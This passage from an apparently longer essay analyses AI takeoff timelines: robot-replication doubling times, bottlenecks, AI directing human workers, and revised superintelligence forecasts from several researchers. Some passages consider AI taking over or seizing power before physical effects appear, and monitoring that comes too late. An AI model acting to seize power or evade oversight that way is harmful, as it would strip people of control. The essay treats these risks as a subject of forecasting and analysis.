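| 1 billion | 80 years | 13.3 years | 5.7 years |

In the accelerating case, the first three doublings take three of the 5.4 years, while there are still fewer than a million robots. So the early doublings matter most, and current technology and supply chains determine how fast they happen.

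The starting number is a weak point of the example because most existing humanoids couldn't build anything. Starting with 10,000 capable robots instead of 100,000 would add 3.3 years to each time in the yearly-doubling column. But companies could convert existing car plants rather than wait for robots to build all the early factories. The world's car plants make about 90 million vehicles a year. If a tenth of that capacity made one robot in place of each car, it would produce nine million robots in a year, more than the first six doublings would add. Suppliers would first have to make enough hands and gearboxes, and nobody knows how long the conversion would take.

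### Where the loop could stall

Supply chains are the most serious difficulty, because a robot can't make another robot by itself. Suppose robots can do 95% of the work of making more robots and people have to do the other 5%. With a fixed number of people, production can rise at most twentyfold, or a little over four doublings. The same formula gives the limit on how much faster thinking can speed up a project. Companies could recruit more people for the remaining jobs, but robot production will stop depending on the number of workers only once robots can do all of those jobs, including repairing each other.

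Raw materials could also run short. Forethought points out that innovation has overcome scarcity in the past. But that took decades, and a new mine often takes more than ten years to open. A copper shortage might only delay an industrial explosion rather than prevent it, but the delay could last several years.

Running the robots would take little energy. If each used 500 watts, 100 million of them would need 50 gigawatts, under 2% of the electricity the world generates. Smelting the metal and running the AI that controls the robots would probably need more.

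An AI could write an application for a new power line in a minute, but officials would still have to approve it and neighbours could object. Forethought's doubling times describe what would be possible if people didn't slow things down. But a government that feared a rival's robot factories might well waive the usual rules, so permits seem more likely to affect where factories are built than whether they are built at all.

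Refusal to share data could matter more. Davidson worries that firms won't hand over records of their office work, and manufacturers have at least as much reason to guard the techniques that make a precision gearbox last. Workers may also refuse to wear cameras all day, since the recordings could train their replacements. Forethought's first stage depends on such recordings. Reed acknowledges that AI companies could get around this by running their own factories, but they would have to rediscover a lot through trial and error.

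### People as AI's hands

An AI could act in the physical world without robots by hiring people. It could watch through a technician's phone, for example, and tell her which valve to turn. Human hands are already better than any robot's, and there are billions of them. A lack of good robots therefore wouldn't by itself stop a superintelligent AI from running experiments, building prototypes or repairing machines from its first day.

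This reply works better for learning than for large-scale effects. A few hundred skilled people could run a great many experiments, which might be enough to get an AI past the learning gate in some fields. Rebuilding a country's industry would take millions of people, who have other jobs and can refuse. A scenario from the blog Dynomight, quoted in a comment on the Inference Magazine essay, starts with people moving the materials and building the factories. The loop gradually speeds up until it can run without them. The blog's author expects a substantial delay before that point, because factories and power plants take people years to build.

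AI-directed workers could shorten that delay by building the first robots. If Forethought's tenfold gain applied to robot production and made the starting stock ten times as large, every entry in the yearly-doubling column would fall by 3.3 years. A more believable twofold gain would reduce each entry by one year.

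## What each view implies for the timing of takeoff

Many forecasters now expect superintelligence in 2027 or 2028. Robots might take more than five years to match 100 million workers, even if they multiplied at an accelerating rate. Both estimates could be right, because an AI that outthinks every expert could exist years before a large robot workforce does.

### Four milestones

A takeoff has at least four milestones that need separate dates:

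- AI takes over AI research.
- AI outperforms the best experts at everything people do at a desk.
- AI outperforms people at physical work, for which it also needs good robots.
- AI changes the physical world on a large scale, for instance by ending most cancer or multiplying industrial output.

People who give a date for takeoff may have different events in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists some of them, such as the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point might come before AI has built any factories.

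The choice of event can shift a forecast by decades. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many of the researchers hadn't thought the question through, and neither date deserves much weight.

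### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In its scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI takes over coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The group chose 2027 because it was the most likely single year, but its members' medians were later. The median can fall after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 before the scenario came out in April 2025.

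*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace the AI 2027 scenario predicted. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on one version of SWE-bench would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, slightly beat the prediction of $18 billion. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives a pace of 75%. By July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their own estimate to about 75%, and in August the group put the pace at 70–90%.

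At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in chips and staff to slow, so they pushed their estimate for the 65% pace later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The group's own forecasts moved later and then earlier again. In December 2025, an improved model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, and Kokotajlo's median was then late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster. (A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an AI can complete with a given reliability.) Kokotajlo also made a large change based on how impressed he was with Claude Opus 4.6, cutting the horizon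 he thought full automation would require from three years to one.

By August, the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the simplest version of this method assumes that the speed-up minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate. If u is the speed-up today, U is the speed-up at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, and d is the doubling time, the wait is

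d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 today, a threshold of 20, and a doubling time of five months. Those estimates imply a wait of about 21 months, until May 2028. But the date depends on today's speed-up, which nobody knows very well. It would be September 2027 with the fourfold speed-up from Anthropic's staff survey, and May 2029 with 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study.

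Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead, and Eli Lifland built the model together and shared its data, but their median forecasts for automated coding differed by more than two years. After weighing several methods, Kokotajlo gave November 2027, Halstead gave January 2029, and Lifland gave January 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### The November forecast

In November, the group changed its dates again in response to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level that the *AI 2027* scenario reaches five months later. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the best human researchers without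 AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

- Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027.
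- Extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Running the group's full model, but keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's 1.7, gives a median of February 2027. Requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May as well moves the date later.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because these methods depend heavily on evidence from one company, much of it either secret or reported by its own staff. The February date is also questionable because in August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation but found no firm one. A result this unlikely under the model means something is wrong with either the model or the measurement, yet the February date assumes both are roughly right.

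They also warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling mistakes, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions.

### Who else changed their mind

Paul Christiano, who proposed the economic test for a slow takeoff in 2018, now sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He puts the risk of AI taking over in that time nearer to 10% than to 1%. He gave these estimates in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), and Mowshowitz treats them as one of the main reactions to METR's report.

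Christiano's new forecast is consistent with his old test for a slow takeoff. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 but robots and factories held it back, growth in world output might still speed up gradually enough for the takeoff to count as slow, even though AI had surpassed people at desk work almost immediately.

Dwarkesh Patel's forecast has moved further. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects it by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He changed his mind in large part because AI had solved hundreds of important problems in mathematics by combining known ideas with great persistence, without any clear ability to ask deep new questions. He argues that this style of work suits AI research even better, because AI companies need methods that work and have little need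 for a theory of why they do.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel still thinks that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that a system like GPT-6 could not do all white-collar work. But he now thinks that automated researchers will supply the missing abilities, so he has changed his mind mostly about what AI research can achieve by itself.

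Mowshowitz is more cautious and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks people should have revised their dates months earlier, based on evidence the companies had already published, and that some are now overreacting. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

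Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Kokotajlo about the software loop itself. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that a software explosion will happen within three years, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but full automation includes far more than automated research, so comparing that date with Kokotajlo's 2027 would greatly exaggerate their disagreement. For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game sold on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

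Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes that automating AI research would soon lead to AI that is superhuman at everything else. METR's evidence concerns AI that does AI research, but people with long timelines mostly doubt this later step, perhaps because the AI would lack data from other fields. It seems right that METR's results shouldn't change the mind of someone who already accepted that AI research would be automated and doubted only what would follow.

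He also doubts that AI has sped up research as much as Anthropic's staff believe. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier AI rather than return to GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates from this that research speeds up about 1.3-fold. That is far below the twelvefold figure from Anthropic's informal polls, but it measures the gain over GPT-5.2, so the gain over having no AI must be larger.

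The main expert survey of 2026 gives a much later date. *Will the AGI 2027 Prediction Be Graded?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the median forecast for AGI from LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, was 2050. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms experts in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. Apart from the cost limit, this is easier than outperforming the very best experts at virtually everything, which the AI Futures Project thinks is about as likely as not before 2028. So different definitions can't explain the gap between the two forecasts. But the panel answered in April and May, before METR's report and most of the year's results in mathematics.

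Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about the previous 18 months. Forecasters with the best records in geopolitics underestimated AI the most, experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, recalls that the main dangers people warned of in 2023 and 2024 didn't arrive on schedule. Both findings can be true, because AI may gain abilities sooner than expected but take longer to affect the world. They give a reason to move LEAP's 2050 date earlier, but Todd's scores cover only 18 months of progress and can't show by how much.

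### The gaps between milestones

The table gives the time each of the four positions implies between one milestone and the next. "Stated" means someone has given the figure, and "inferred" means it follows roughly from their other claims.

| Position | From automated AI research to beating experts at all desk work | From there to beating people at physical work | From there to large physical effects |
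|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Hours to weeks (Yudkowsky, stated); two years at most (Byrnes, stated) | Days to months (inferred) | Weeks to months (inferred) |
| Software explosion | About one year (Kokotajlo, stated) or two (Lifland, stated) | Up to two years (inferred) | Two or three years after desk work (inferred) |
| Skill learnt by acting | Several years (Reed, stated) | Little or none (inferred) | Effects begin before AI beats experts at all desk work (inferred) |
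| Physical delays | Possibly months (inferred) | Several years (inferred) | Five to ten years after desk work, in biology (Amodei, stated); decades (Narayanan and Kapoor, stated) |

Some of the stated figures don't fit the columns exactly. Kokotajlo and Lifland count from automated coding, which comes before automated research, and they gave these medians in February 2026. Their November forecast implies a shorter gap, perhaps only months. Byrnes counts from when a new kind of AI first does anything impressive.

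The later figures for a software explosion come from the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI has automated enough of the economy by 2030 to survive without people. That is fast even compared with Forethought's estimates, in which the number of robots at first takes about a year to double. If the scenario is right about desk work but wrong about robots, the figure in the last column could easily grow to five or ten years.

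Tom Davidson guesses that AI would take over most of the work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion. If the explosion itself took a year, AI would be doing most of that work about two years after it took over AI research. But he was estimating how fast AI could learn the jobs, and hospitals or government offices might take much longer to let it do them.

Reed thinks AI will become superhuman in most fields only by working in them, so people would see it changing the economy before it surpassed the best experts. In the other views, superintelligence could come before those economic changes.

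Even if everyone agreed that AI will take over AI research at, say, the end of 2027, most of the dispute about the length of takeoff would remain. On Kokotajlo's figures, AI would beat experts at desk work by about the end of 2028 and transform much of the economy in the early 2030s. On Reed's, it would beat experts at desk work only in the early or mid 2030s. On Amodei's, a century of progress in biology might be complete between 2033 and 2039. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the economy to take until at least the 2040s to adapt.

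Single figures also don't show how unsure people are. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, estimates how long AI will take to get from handling nine in ten knowledge-work jobs to clearly outclassing the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 25% chance that it takes less than a year, 50% less than four years, and 75% less than ten. His range covers nearly every desk-work figure in the table.

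### How much warning there would be

METR published its assessment about twelve weeks after its staff started work at Anthropic. A similar assessment would take up nearly a quarter of a one-year takeoff and about an eighth of Lifland's two-year takeoff. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI could be superintelligent before the assessment was finished. If he is right, no monitoring would help much, and any precautions would have to be in place before the takeoff began.

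The earliest signs of a software explosion would appear inside AI companies. Patel mentions one that OpenAI has published. The tenth of its researchers who use AI most went from spending about $1,000 a day on coding agents at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Their spending doubled roughly every month, although this measures how much they use AI, not how much they gain from it. Outsiders could also watch how long each generation of models takes and how far the companies' internal models are ahead of the public ones.

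In that case, the wider economy would be a poor guide to how close takeoff is. In most of the futures he considers, Alexander expects superhuman AI to arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading through workplaces, so employment and growth figures could look fairly ordinary until very late.

If Reed is right, the useful signs of approaching takeoff are mostly outside the laboratories. They include whether AI companies are buying records of skilled work, whether customers let them train on private data, and how much practice a new model needs to learn an unfamiliar job. Without progress on these, a company with fully automated research would still be years from general superintelligence. A government that looked only at the company's internal figures might stop development much earlier than it needed to. Erdil already thinks it is too early for a pause.

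Someone who watches only laboratories may raise the alarm years too soon, which could be expensive. Watching only the economy is the worse mistake, because the first warning may come when there is little left to decide. Olson reports a warning from AI pioneers that the "window for action may close" once AI begins to improve itself.

Slow physical effects wouldn't necessarily give people more time to prevent a disaster, because an AI might be able to seize power, or help someone else do so, long before it had cured any diseases. Christiano is especially worried about theft. He wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, and a company that saw its own models going wrong could no longer risk slowing down.

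Because the predicted dates vary, Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than a takeoff in 2027 would leave, or if it depends on something decisive happening that year. Toby Ord's range is even wider, with an 80% chance that AGI is between 3 and 100 years away, according to *monday ai radar 18*. That raises the question of whether people who work on AI safety should rush to have an effect now or spend years building skills and institutions.
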